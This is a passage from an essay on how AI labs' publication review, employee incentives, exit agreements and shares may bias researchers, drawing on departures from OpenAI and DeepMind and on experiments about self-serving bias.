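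One of her proposals was a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over which conversations OpenAI could use for advertising and what it had to tell users. Employees who wanted to know how advertising affected people could then ask someone other than their managers.

### Miles Brundage's reasons

eWeek and Gizmodo present Miles Brundage as an earlier case of the same problem. He left in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, where he had led the group that included the economists. But his own account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is milder. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought some restrictions were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but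 wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

Brundage didn't accuse anyone of hiding a result. Slow review by many departments can discourage a researcher even if every reviewer means well, and it most harms work that is useful only if published quickly, such as advice on a law under debate.

He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but was sure he hadn't fully succeeded, and he knew people discounted what he said because OpenAI paid him. Warnings that AI was improving fast, for instance, sounded like hype when they came from industry. Both problems would have remained even if OpenAI had approved every paper he wrote. He still thought many people should work at OpenAI, but that policy research belonged outside a lab more often than safety and security work did.

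### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Authors had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing.

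Google had an obvious commercial reason to hold back research. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT models. A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the lab releasing that paper now, as Márquez notes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

But protecting inventions doesn't explain all the reported decisions. In *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz describes two papers that DeepMind allegedly blocked. One compared Google's Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The other revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT, and DeepMind may have stopped it to avoid looking combative. Neither decision seems to have depended on whether the paper was correct.

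DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and produced hundreds of papers a year. It said that telling researchers early what they could publish kept them from wasting effort. It also said it followed the usual practice of giving the affected company time to fix security flaws before publishing them.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI models, had described the problem under his own name a month earlier. In *Career Update* (2025) he wrote that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, and that he had managed it only through his "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leaders and praised his immediate managers. He pointed out that anyone looking at his list of publications would have thought he was doing fine.

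Carlini moved to Anthropic for a year. After talking with its staff for more than twenty hours, he believed the company would let him publish work on safety and security, though he admitted that it might not give everyone the same assurances. Anthropic doesn't publish how it trains its best models either, but Carlini could accept that rule because it didn't cover the work he wanted to do.

### How review changes what people study

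A company that reviews only finished papers can still influence which studies people begin. Suppose a researcher has time for four studies a year, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of papers about the time AI saves but only 30 per cent of papers about the jobs it eliminates. Two studies on each subject would yield 2.4 published papers on average, while four on time savings would yield 3.6. A researcher whose career depends on publications therefore has a reason to avoid studying job losses. If researchers all switched to time savings, refusals would fall from 1.6 to 0.4 per researcher a year, and the lab could truthfully report that it rarely blocks a paper.

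The evidence that DeepMind delays or blocks papers is fairly good. It comes from several anonymous scientists and from Carlini, and the company acknowledged changing its policy. The evidence about OpenAI consists only of general descriptions of caution. There is also some evidence that researchers learn which papers will be approved. DeepMind presents early guidance as a benefit, which can save effort only if researchers use it to decide what to work on. They have a strong motive to do so, because a researcher who can't publish has trouble finding the next job. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* quotes one scientist who called a ban on publishing "a career killer".

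The claim that researchers then stop proposing unwelcome studies is an inference, because nobody has published a count of proposals at either lab from before and after the rules changed. Carlini and Brundage describe leaving rather than quietly dropping a subject in order to stay, and people who did drop one have little reason to say so.

Social media companies provide closer evidence. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, recount allegations by four Meta employees who gave internal documents to the US Congress. The employees said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also accused Meta of deleting evidence of harm, and Meta answered that any deletions would have protected children's privacy.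 If the employees are right about the lawyers' advice, Meta discouraged research before there were any results to review.

Some of the same researchers later looked for an effect on topics. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49 per cent had at least one author with recent ties to a technology company through funding, collaboration or employment. They sorted the papers into five subjects, three of which had roughly the share of tied papers expected if ties made no difference to topic. Tied papers were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users for harm, but the researchers acknowledge they can't show that industry money caused it. Most of the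 papers' authors were academics, whom a company can't assign to a project or dismiss.

The pattern could also arise without anyone changing topic. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for cases where a company supports scientists whose interests already suit it and lets them work freely. In a lab, people who want to study job losses might resign or never apply, while those who remain study what they would have chosen anyway. The departures from OpenAI's economics team are as consistent with this explanation as with self-censorship.

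DeepMind's hiring figures may reflect such a process, but they can't isolate the effect of the tighter publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2023 the lab hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. The founder of the firm that compiled the figures said the decline coincided with the tighter rules, but staff also mentioned rivals' pay, the prospect of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and low morale.

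Selection of either kind makes it harder for employees to judge their own work. The finding that AI saves people 40 to 60 minutes a day may be correct and useful. It misleads the public only if the company holds back findings that would balance it, and the economist who wrote the favourable paper may never learn whether the company did so.

### The case for company review

Any company checks what appears under its name, and an AI lab has particular reasons to. A paper on how people use ChatGPT could expose private conversations, and a security paper could help attackers. A shaky forecast of mass unemployment would attract far more attention with OpenAI's name on it than without. Outsiders who haven't seen the rejected drafts can't tell whether reviewers rejected them because they were embarrassing or because they were poor work.

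These are good reasons to check papers for privacy, security and accuracy, but they don't justify blocking an accurate comparison because Gemini did worse. Reviewers who care about accuracy should be equally strict with good and bad news. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues found an uneven standard in research involving Meta. In an internal study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 10 per cent of the time. Studies of possible harm during the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of outcomes examined. One of them found a 2.6 per cent drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. After the correction, the probability was 7.6 per cent, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have passed the test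 used for benefits. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the problem is the easier test used in the favourable study.

Defenders of company review can also point out that unhappy researchers are free to leave and publish elsewhere. Hitzig published her criticism within days, and Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff page lists his subjects as AI capabilities and how to measure them, so at least in his main job, he no longer studies AI's effect on employment.

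People who leave OpenAI can still voice their opinions, subject to whatever they signed, but they lose access to its data. To measure how advertising in ChatGPT affects users, for example, Hitzig would need records that OpenAI controls. In June 2026, the company invited independent economists to propose projects using its tools and data (OpenAI, 2026). It chooses projects partly by how well they fit its own priorities, and those it accepts go through "review processes". The announcement doesn't specify whether OpenAI can stop economists from publishing their results.

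## Whether employees' views drift: the argument and the experiments

Tom Cunningham, Zoë Hitzig and Miles Brundage each noticed that the job conflicted with something they cared about, and each left. An employee whose standards had changed along with the job might not have noticed a conflict. Some critics of AI labs think employees' standards usually do change this way, even when they join to make AI safer.

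### The case for expecting drift

*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) makes the argument bluntly. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. She told lab employees who hoped to influence their company that they were deluded and should quit. She argued that one newcomer could not change a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She called these employees "frogboiled", after the fable of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up too slowly for it to notice.

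A commenter named Jason, who took no side on whether people should work at labs, identified two claims the argument depends on. The first is that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement. The second is that they overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them. According to the argument, a lab's pay, status and colleagues change employees' beliefs more than they realise, and employees take no precautions because they expect to be the ones influencing others. The conclusion is that they eventually approve work they would have refused when they arrived.

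Pay can affect belief without anyone lying. A researcher who would lose a lot by leaving has a motive to look harder for flaws in arguments against the lab than in arguments for it.

Colleagues can have a similar effect even if they are honest. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most lab employees who praise the company's work mean what they say, but work there partly because they believe in its decisions. Suppose half of all AI researchers think a certain lab does more harm than good, and hardly any of them apply there. A newcomer will find that nearly everyone at the lab approves of it. Their agreement is weak evidence that the lab is doing good, but it will seem stronger to someone who spends every day with them.

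The argument also depends on employees not knowing how far the job has shifted their views. An employee who knew could correct for it, just as someone who knows their bathroom scales read two kilos too high can subtract two kilos.

The last step of the argument, that people whose views have softened will approve work they would once have refused, is the hardest to defend. A researcher who used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and now puts it at 15 may still turn down all the same assignments. The change matters only if it is large or the assignments are borderline.

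### How the question can shift

A lab rarely needs to tell a safety researcher to stop working on safety. Managers can instead propose projects whose benefit to safety is arguable. Critics of lab work compare this to talking with someone who stands too close and steps forward whenever you step back, until you make a scene, walk away or put up with it. A junior researcher who can say no only a few times before losing the manager's goodwill will save those refusals for clear cases. Over time, the researcher goes from asking how much a project can be expected to help safety to asking whether it might help at all.

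A project can pass the test "might this help safety?" and still have a negative expected value. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of improving safety by 20 units and a 90 per cent chance of doing 5 units of harm, perhaps by making a model more powerful without making it any safer. Its expected value is (0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 5) = 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 units. Almost anything in an AI lab would pass the test, because the test doesn't account for how likely the benefit is or what happens if it doesn't occur.

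The researcher may reach such a bad project gradually. Suppose the first assignment has the same possible outcomes but a 30 per cent chance of success, which makes it worth +2.5 units. The chance of success then falls by 5 percentage points with each project, so the next four are worth +1.25, 0, −1.25 and −2.5. Someone who checks only that each project is not much worse than the one before will accept all five, including the last, whose expected harm is as large as the first project's expected benefit.

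A researcher can also ask the right question but overestimate the chance of success. With these outcomes, a project breaks even at a 20 per cent chance of success. If a year among enthusiastic colleagues raises the researcher's estimate from 10 to 25 per cent, the expected value becomes +1.25 and the project looks worthwhile. A friend can easily tell when the researcher is asking the wrong question by asking for the probability and size of the harm. Showing that 25 per cent is too high is much harder, because nobody measures safety in units or will run the project a hundred times to see how often it succeeds.

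### The replies

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher, replied in the same discussion that Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful if taken literally. He said her claim that corruption was inevitable did not match his impression of people at the labs, and asked what had led her to that view and what the corruption looked like. Elmore had acknowledged leaving out a lot of the evidence, and her post does not describe any particular person whose views changed.

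His impression is some evidence, though drift is hard to observe from outside. Employees who plainly kept their judgement are better evidence that drift isn't inevitable. Jan Leike fought for his team's computing power and resigned, and more than 1,300 lab employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development. These cases refute the claim that everyone drifts, but they are little help in estimating how many people do, because employees who drift have no reason to announce it.

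Anecdotes on the other side are just as hard to interpret. According to a friend, one former OpenAI employee had thought carefully about the job and decided it was good safety work, but a few months after quitting was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. Perhaps the lab had distorted the employee's judgement and it recovered after they left. Or perhaps the employee adopted the opinions of new friends, as they had once adopted those of their colleagues.

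People's views may also change because the facts change. Elmore herself thought in 2016 that putting safety-minded people into OpenAI was a good idea. She changed her mind after ChatGPT made the race commercial and OpenAI's safety teams turned out, in her view, to be expendable. Few people would call that drift, because she can point to the events that persuaded her. Lab employees lived through the same years and saw more of the models, so some of them may have changed their minds for equally good reasons.

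Defenders of lab work also say that employees influence their colleagues as well as being influenced by them, and one person who replied to Elmore gave this as a reason to take a lab job. Jason pointed out that the influence people exert across a group must equal the influence they receive. This is compatible with both sides of the argument. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees who all rate the danger of AI at 5 out of 10, and a newcomer rates it at 10. Everyone then moves halfway towards the new average, which is barely above 5. The newcomer's rating drops by about 2.5 points, while each of the others' ratings rises by about 0.0025 points, for a total rise of about 2.5.

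The newcomer in this example has influenced the lab exactly as much as the lab has influenced the newcomer. But a thousand employees who are each 0.0025 points more worried will probably go on making the same decisions, while the newcomer may start accepting work they would have turned down. The outcome would be better if the newcomer were unusually persuasive, advised on one important decision, or joined along with a hundred people who thought alike. Elmore's point about size therefore applies to some extent to a junior hire at a company with thousands of staff, and much less to a senior one.

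Elmore also thinks lab jobs keep people quiet, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, want to stay employable or defer to friends who work there. Cotton-Barratt replied that this was a bigger problem for people seeking jobs in AI policy, and that lab experience gives people expertise and a better platform. He thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety would have had much less effect on public debate if an unaffiliated group had published it. Keeping quiet may also lead people to change their minds, since psychologists have long found that people who act against their beliefs often resolve the discomfort by changing those beliefs.

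### What happens when people are given a side

The best-known experiments on the subject come from research on lawsuits. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, studied why people fail to settle disputes when settling would leave both sides better off. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the design. Pairs of participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had thirty minutes to agree on a payment. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money. Both paid "legal fees" for delay, and if they never agreed, the real judge's award of $30,560 applied, with further fees.

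Before negotiating, each participant privately guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They also said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. The researchers varied only when participants learned which side they were on. Half the pairs learned this before reading the testimony, and half after reading it and making their guesses. Both groups had the same facts and the same financial interests when they began negotiating. Yet 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their side from the start failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the others.

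The likely explanation is that people who already have a side interpret the evidence in that side's favour, which is easier than revising a fair estimate they have already made. The bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this bias, though it was only a dollar.

The result has not held up as well as its fame suggests. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers, which gave them tighter control. Participants who knew their side first again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. They judged the replication a success, partly because the participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments fully accounted for the lower settlement rate. But when they compared how well the original effect and no effect explained their data, they found no effect more credible. Knowing one's side first probably does make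 settlement less likely, but probably by less than the original gap between 28 and 6 per cent suggests.

Telling people to be fair may not help much. In an experiment in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), participants investigated a case of university cheating, some for the university and some for the student. The researchers told them all to be fair and objective, but the participants' judgements still leaned towards their own side.

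Professionals are also susceptible, though perhaps only slightly. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. When the auditors had to value the disputed items themselves, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

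The effect was small, but it came from a single line in the instructions. The auditors had no client to please and plenty of reason to be careful. Their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice. Age and experience made no difference. Most of the auditors in both groups still rejected most of the accounts. Their role seems to have affected about eight decisions in a hundred, presumably the close ones. If drift happens in a lab, one would expect it to begin with close decisions too.

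### Whether money makes it worse

In a second experiment, Moore and his co-authors separated the effect of having a client from the effect of pay. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. The groups had to agree on a price for a company called E-Settle, which eight professors of accounting and finance had valued at $14 million. Each adviser first read the client's estimate and gave an opinion publicly. Then the adviser wrote an estimate that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the professors' figure.

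The advisers had good reason to set aside their client's point of view at that stage, but on average the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Reading the client's estimate first may have pulled their own estimates towards it, though the gap between the two groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for the client's estimate.

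The researchers also paid the advisers in different ways. Some received a flat $9, some had a share in the client's success, and others could earn up to $10 in "future business" if the client chose to reward them. The method of payment made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates. Even advisers on a flat fee gave private estimates that favoured the client.

This result doesn't rule out an effect of pay. The experiment had only 56 advisers across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny, and nobody has tested how several million dollars in shares affects a person's private estimates.

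Pay did affect what the advisers told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or a share of the profits endorsed the client's estimate unchanged, compared with 17 per cent of those hoping for future business. Two thirds of the changes suggested by advisers hoping for future business were more extreme than the client's estimate, so their changes were not a sign of independence. An employee who wants a promotion may likewise argue for the company's plan more strongly than the manager does.

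The same experiment offers the most direct evidence that people underestimate their own bias. The researchers asked the advisers how much their role had moved their private estimates. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by $0.89 million on average, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Those guesses add up to a gap of about $1 million between the two sides, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million. In a third experiment with another 112 people, the gap was $5.2 million, and the advisers' guesses accounted for $1.75 million of it. The advisers knew their role had biased them, but they put the effect at only an eighth to a third of its actual size.

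The advisers were also overconfident. In the third experiment, 57 per cent of them bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25 per cent were right.

That experiment was meant to test whether personal relationships bias advisers. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns and hobbies. The conversation made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but that difference could well have been due to chance. A few minutes of small talk is very different from years of friendship with colleagues, so the result does little to show that friendships at a lab leave employees' judgement unaffected.

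Moore and his co-authors offer a tentative explanation for the weak effect of money. People who favour a client for pay can tell themselves that they did it for the money and keep their real opinion. Without that excuse, they more easily believe what they have been saying. If that is right, an engineer who admits to working at a lab for the salary may be less likely to drift than a colleague who took the job for the mission. The experiments did not test this directly.

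Money seems to influence people's judgement more when they learn about it early. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission for recommending a particular one. Advisers were more likely to recommend that investment if they learned which one carried the commission before they examined the two, rather than after. All the advisers knew about the commission when they gave their advice, but those who heard about it early had more opportunity to persuade themselves that the profitable recommendation was also the right one.

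The timing in these experiments suggests that employees' views may drift more on individual projects than on AI in general. People who come to a lab usually have settled opinions on whether AI is dangerous, formed before they had a side, and those opinions may be quite hard to shift. They first hear about most individual projects after they join, when they already know what the company wants. An employee could therefore stay as worried about AI in general as on the first day and still judge each new assignment too generously. That would fit the many lab employees who describe the danger frankly and keep building the models, although some of them do so because they believe their lab will be more careful than others.

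### Gradual and sudden change

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show drift. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. The paper followed a series of financial scandals in which auditors had failed to act independently. Those scandals show that a whole profession can fail in this way, but they can't show whether the auditors' standards slipped gradually or were low to begin with.

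*When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested gradual change more directly. Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of how much money was in a jar. They were more willing to approve inflated estimates when the inflation had grown a little at a time than when it had jumped. This is close to the five projects that each get slightly worse, but the finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it, because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in other papers. She denies doing so.

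Some evidence points the other way. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with a bribery game. Participants were more likely to commit serious bribery when they could do it straight away than when they had to work up to it through smaller bribes, possibly because a single bad act is easier to excuse than a series.

The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Gino and Bazerman studied whether people notice someone else's misconduct, while Köbis and his colleagues studied whether people commit it themselves. A lab employee may be in both positions, reviewing other teams' work and choosing what to work on. But both studies involved plainly dishonest conduct. A researcher who accepts a project with a 15 per cent chance of helping safety breaks no rule and deceives nobody, so neither study closely matches that decision.

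### How far this applies to people in AI labs

In most of these experiments, students or young adults played a role for about an hour, with very little at stake. A job lasts for years, which could make the effect much stronger. But a job could also weaken the effect, because researchers find out whether their projects worked, while participants in the lawsuit experiment had no chance to learn from earlier cases.

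Studies of people in real jobs have the same selection problem as the research on social media companies. Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers' predictions about their own cases favour their side, but that lawyers also choose which side to work for. Likewise, if Anthropic's staff trust Anthropic more than outsiders do, the job may have changed their minds, or people who already trusted Anthropic may have applied.

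Autor also describes a survey in which negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards listed the other districts they considered a fair comparison for teachers' pay. The two sides' lists differed in self-serving ways, and strikes were more likely where the lists differed more. The negotiators were experienced and had real money at stake, though some may have answered strategically rather than sincerely. Lab employees make similar comparisons when they defend their employer as more careful than its rivals. An employee who compares the lab with its most reckless competitor will nearly always be reassured, but could instead compare it with what it promised three years earlier.

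The experiments also gave each participant one of two sides to represent, in a lawsuit or a company sale, whereas a lab has many roles. A safety tester's job is to find faults in the model, so judging by the experiments, a tester would lean towards finding them. If people take on the outlook of their role, joining a lab's safety team should affect them quite differently from joining its sales team. The danger of drift would be greatest when someone changes teams or when their team's purpose changes.

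Some people are probably more susceptible than others. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure are better suited to lab work, but there is little research on how to recognise them. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students from twelve US law schools to one side of an injury case, and describe their study as the first to test whether some people are more prone to these biases than others. They examined only one of the many traits that might matter, the need for clear answers over ambiguity. Self-assessment is no substitute for such research, because the advisers in the E-Settle experiments judged their own resistance badly.

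No published study appears to have measured the views of the same people before and after they joined an AI lab. Starting one would not be hard. Researchers could ask people with job offers to estimate the danger from AI and to say which of twenty described projects they would refuse, then ask again each year, including after they left. They would also need to follow people who declined similar offers, since everyone's views have changed as AI has advanced. Suppose those who joined lowered their estimate of the danger from 30 to 20 per cent over two years, and those who declined lowered theirs from 30 to 22. Eight of the ten points would then be unrelated to working at a lab. The other two could come from the job, or from differences between people who accept such offers and those who decline.

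Such a study would show whether employees' views change, but not whether the new views are worse. To test that, it would have to include questions whose answers become known later, such as whether a planned safety method will work by a certain date. If employees became less worried and also better at predicting, they were probably learning from their colleagues.

### Protections against drift

Jason suggested several precautions for people who decide to join a lab anyway, though he allowed that they might all fail. One was to live well below a lab salary and save most of the difference. A researcher who spends a third of their take-home pay saves two years' living costs in every year of work, while one who spends nine tenths needs nine years to save one year's costs. The researcher who saves more can afford to resign at almost any time, and so has less reason to avoid the thought that resigning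 might be right.

Having savings does more to help employees leave a lab than to keep their judgement sound. The advisers on a flat fee were biased even though they had nothing to lose by being impartial, so a researcher with ten years' expenses in the bank may drift too. Savings also don't change how much an employee stands to lose in unvested shares.

Having friends outside the lab addresses the problem more directly. Jason argued for this because people who get all their support from colleagues may stay at the lab just to keep it. 80,000 Hours adds that nobody should end up talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company. It suggests that researchers could spend some of their working time with a safety group elsewhere, and it considers close contact with people trying to reduce the risks from AI the most important precaution.

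Those friends need to be independent in their opinions as well as their pay. Elmore complains that people outside the labs go easy on them out of loyalty to friends inside, and a circle made up only of campaigners against AI would push the employee the other way. Because of confidentiality, an outside adviser often can't see the project and has to rely on the employee's description, which may already be slanted. The employee can reduce that problem by describing the project in general terms, along with the best alternative use of the same time, without saying which one the company prefers.

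Asking yourself whether the job has biased you is unlikely to be enough, since the advisers asked themselves and saw only part of the effect. A more specific exercise worked better in a follow-up to the lawsuit experiments. Babcock and two colleagues told some participants that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write down the weaknesses in theirs before negotiating. According to Spamann, this eliminated both the bias and the failures to settle. Autor cautions that participants in such studies are inexperienced, have little at stake and may be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Still, writing out the best case against a project takes half an hour, and a researcher can do it before reading the manager's case in favour.

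Reviews on a fixed date make it harder to put off an awkward question. 80,000 Hours recommends constantly asking whether you could still leave, and watching for changes in your role. It has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for jobs in reducing catastrophic risk to try out for other roles instead. Before the first day, a newcomer could write down what the job is for, which kinds of work they would turn down, and how likely they think it is that the main project will help. Jason also proposed public commitments to reconsider or leave under certain conditions, and some Anthropic staff have since put such commitments in writing. Leo Gao has proposed a pledge not to do capabilities work at all.

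At each review, the employee compares the old and new answers, ideally with someone from outside. A changed answer doesn't prove drift, because the old one may have been naive. But if the estimate for a project has risen from 10 to 25 per cent, the employee should be able to say which result raised it, such as a successful experiment. If the only reason is that everyone on the team seems confident, the employee should go back to 10 per cent, which is too low to make the project worth doing.

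## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblower laws

An employee who concludes that a project will do more harm than good still has to refuse to work on it, and may lose their job for refusing. People who leave a company normally keep their vested shares, but until May 2024 OpenAI could threaten to take those too.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

On 17 May 2024, in the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to accept a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company and had no end date. Staff who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so they couldn't warn colleagues who were about to leave. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares. People who meant to leave quietly could sign and keep their shares, so the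 terms penalised criticism more than resignation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had quit in April, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested shares he risked at nearly $2 million. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a value of about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said the shares made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. If the Times's figure and his percentage are both right, losing the shares would have left the family with at most $300,000.

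Kokotajlo was prepared to give up this money, but OpenAI never took his shares, although some accounts say he gave it up. After the Vox report, Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anybody's vested shares and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company papers from 2023, signed by Altman, that contained similar provisions. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

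Sayidali and her co-authors credit media coverage for this retreat and say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. He could not have counted on that coverage when he refused.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

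The letter asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and to stop using vested pay to punish such criticism. It also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It said staff should be free to discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets, and that companies should not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

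All of these requests were about speaking, so a company could grant every one of them and still require employees to work on projects they had publicly warned about.

### What a refusal costs

The expected cost of refusing an assignment is roughly the chance that the company dismisses you for it, multiplied by what you would lose if it did. In an invented example, two engineers, Ana and Ben, each put the chance of dismissal at 10 per cent and would each lose about $100,000 in pay while looking for another job. Ana would also lose $900,000 of unvested shares, while all of Ben's shares have vested. The expected cost of refusing is therefore 0.1 × ($900,000 + $100,000) = $100,000 for Ana and 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 for Ben.

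Suppose Ana and Ben agree completely that a project is wrong, and each would pay up to $50,000 to stay out of it. If refusing would cost Ana more than that and Ben less, Ben will refuse and Ana will do the work. A manager who saw only their decisions might conclude that Ana had no objection.

Resigning would cost Ana the full $1 million. Refusing an assignment seems less costly, but the risk of dismissal adds up over repeated refusals. If she refuses five assignments, each with a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, the chance that she loses her job at some point is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

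Terms like OpenAI's would have removed most of Ben's advantage. Suppose he and Ana each also hold $2 million of vested shares and would want to criticise the company publicly if it dismissed them. Refusing would then cost Ana 0.1 × $3 million = $300,000 and Ben 0.1 × $2.1 million = $210,000.

This calculation assumes that every dollar matters equally, but people don't value money that way. A person with $10 million in the bank can fairly calmly take a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Someone in Kokotajlo's position would be risking a house or a child's education.

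Once an employee sells vested shares, the company can't take back the money. If Ben sold half of his before the dispute, his cost under the old OpenAI terms would fall from $210,000 to $110,000. Ana can't protect her unvested shares this way. Selling may also require the employer's cooperation, because staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges it. OpenAI's old documents let it exclude former employees from such sales, so a critic who kept their shares might still have been unable to sell them.

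A pledge to give shares to charity can make refusing easier, but only if the employee cares less about the charity's money than her own. Suppose Ana has pledged 80 per cent of her shares and cares only about her own money. Dismissal would then cost her $180,000 in shares and $100,000 in pay, which makes the expected cost of refusing $28,000. She would pay $50,000 to avoid the project, so she refuses. If she cares about the charity's money as much as her own, she still stands to lose the full $1 million. The pledge might even make the assignment easier to accept, since she could tell herself that she was doing it for the charity. Shares she has already donated no longer affect her decision, though she can normally donate only those that have vested.

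Staff waiting for a planned public offering have more to lose by refusing. If Ana worked at OpenAI and thought its expected listing had an even chance of doubling the value of her shares, and would otherwise leave it unchanged, she would value her unvested shares at $1.35 million and a refusal would cost her $145,000. Once the shares trade and any limits on selling expire, she can sell what has vested, and only the unvested part still depends on keeping her job. Anthropic's staff began to reach that point in November 2026. The pressure to comply is therefore probably greatest in the months before a listing, when staff have the most to gain by waiting and few ways to sell.

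Shares can influence employees who are in no danger of dismissal. The post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that if a lab stopped capabilities work for safety reasons, the researchers affected might rebel or join a rival. One commenter suggested paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another suggested that labs buy back shares already given out. With $2.9 million in shares, Ana would lose $290,000 if a pause cut the price by a tenth. Her refusal to work on one project would not move the price, but her shares give her a reason to hope that the work is safe enough to continue.

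Some employees also face noncompete clauses. HR Grapevine (2025) describes contracts that bar former Google DeepMind staff from joining competitors for up to 12 months, typically on continued salary. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that Google called its terms standard for the market and told Business Insider that it used them selectively. California does not enforce such clauses. The salary covers most of the financial loss, but others may do a researcher's work first during a year away.

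### Guessing the chance of dismissal

Ana can look up how many unvested shares she has, but she has to guess the chance of dismissal, probably from what happened to colleagues.

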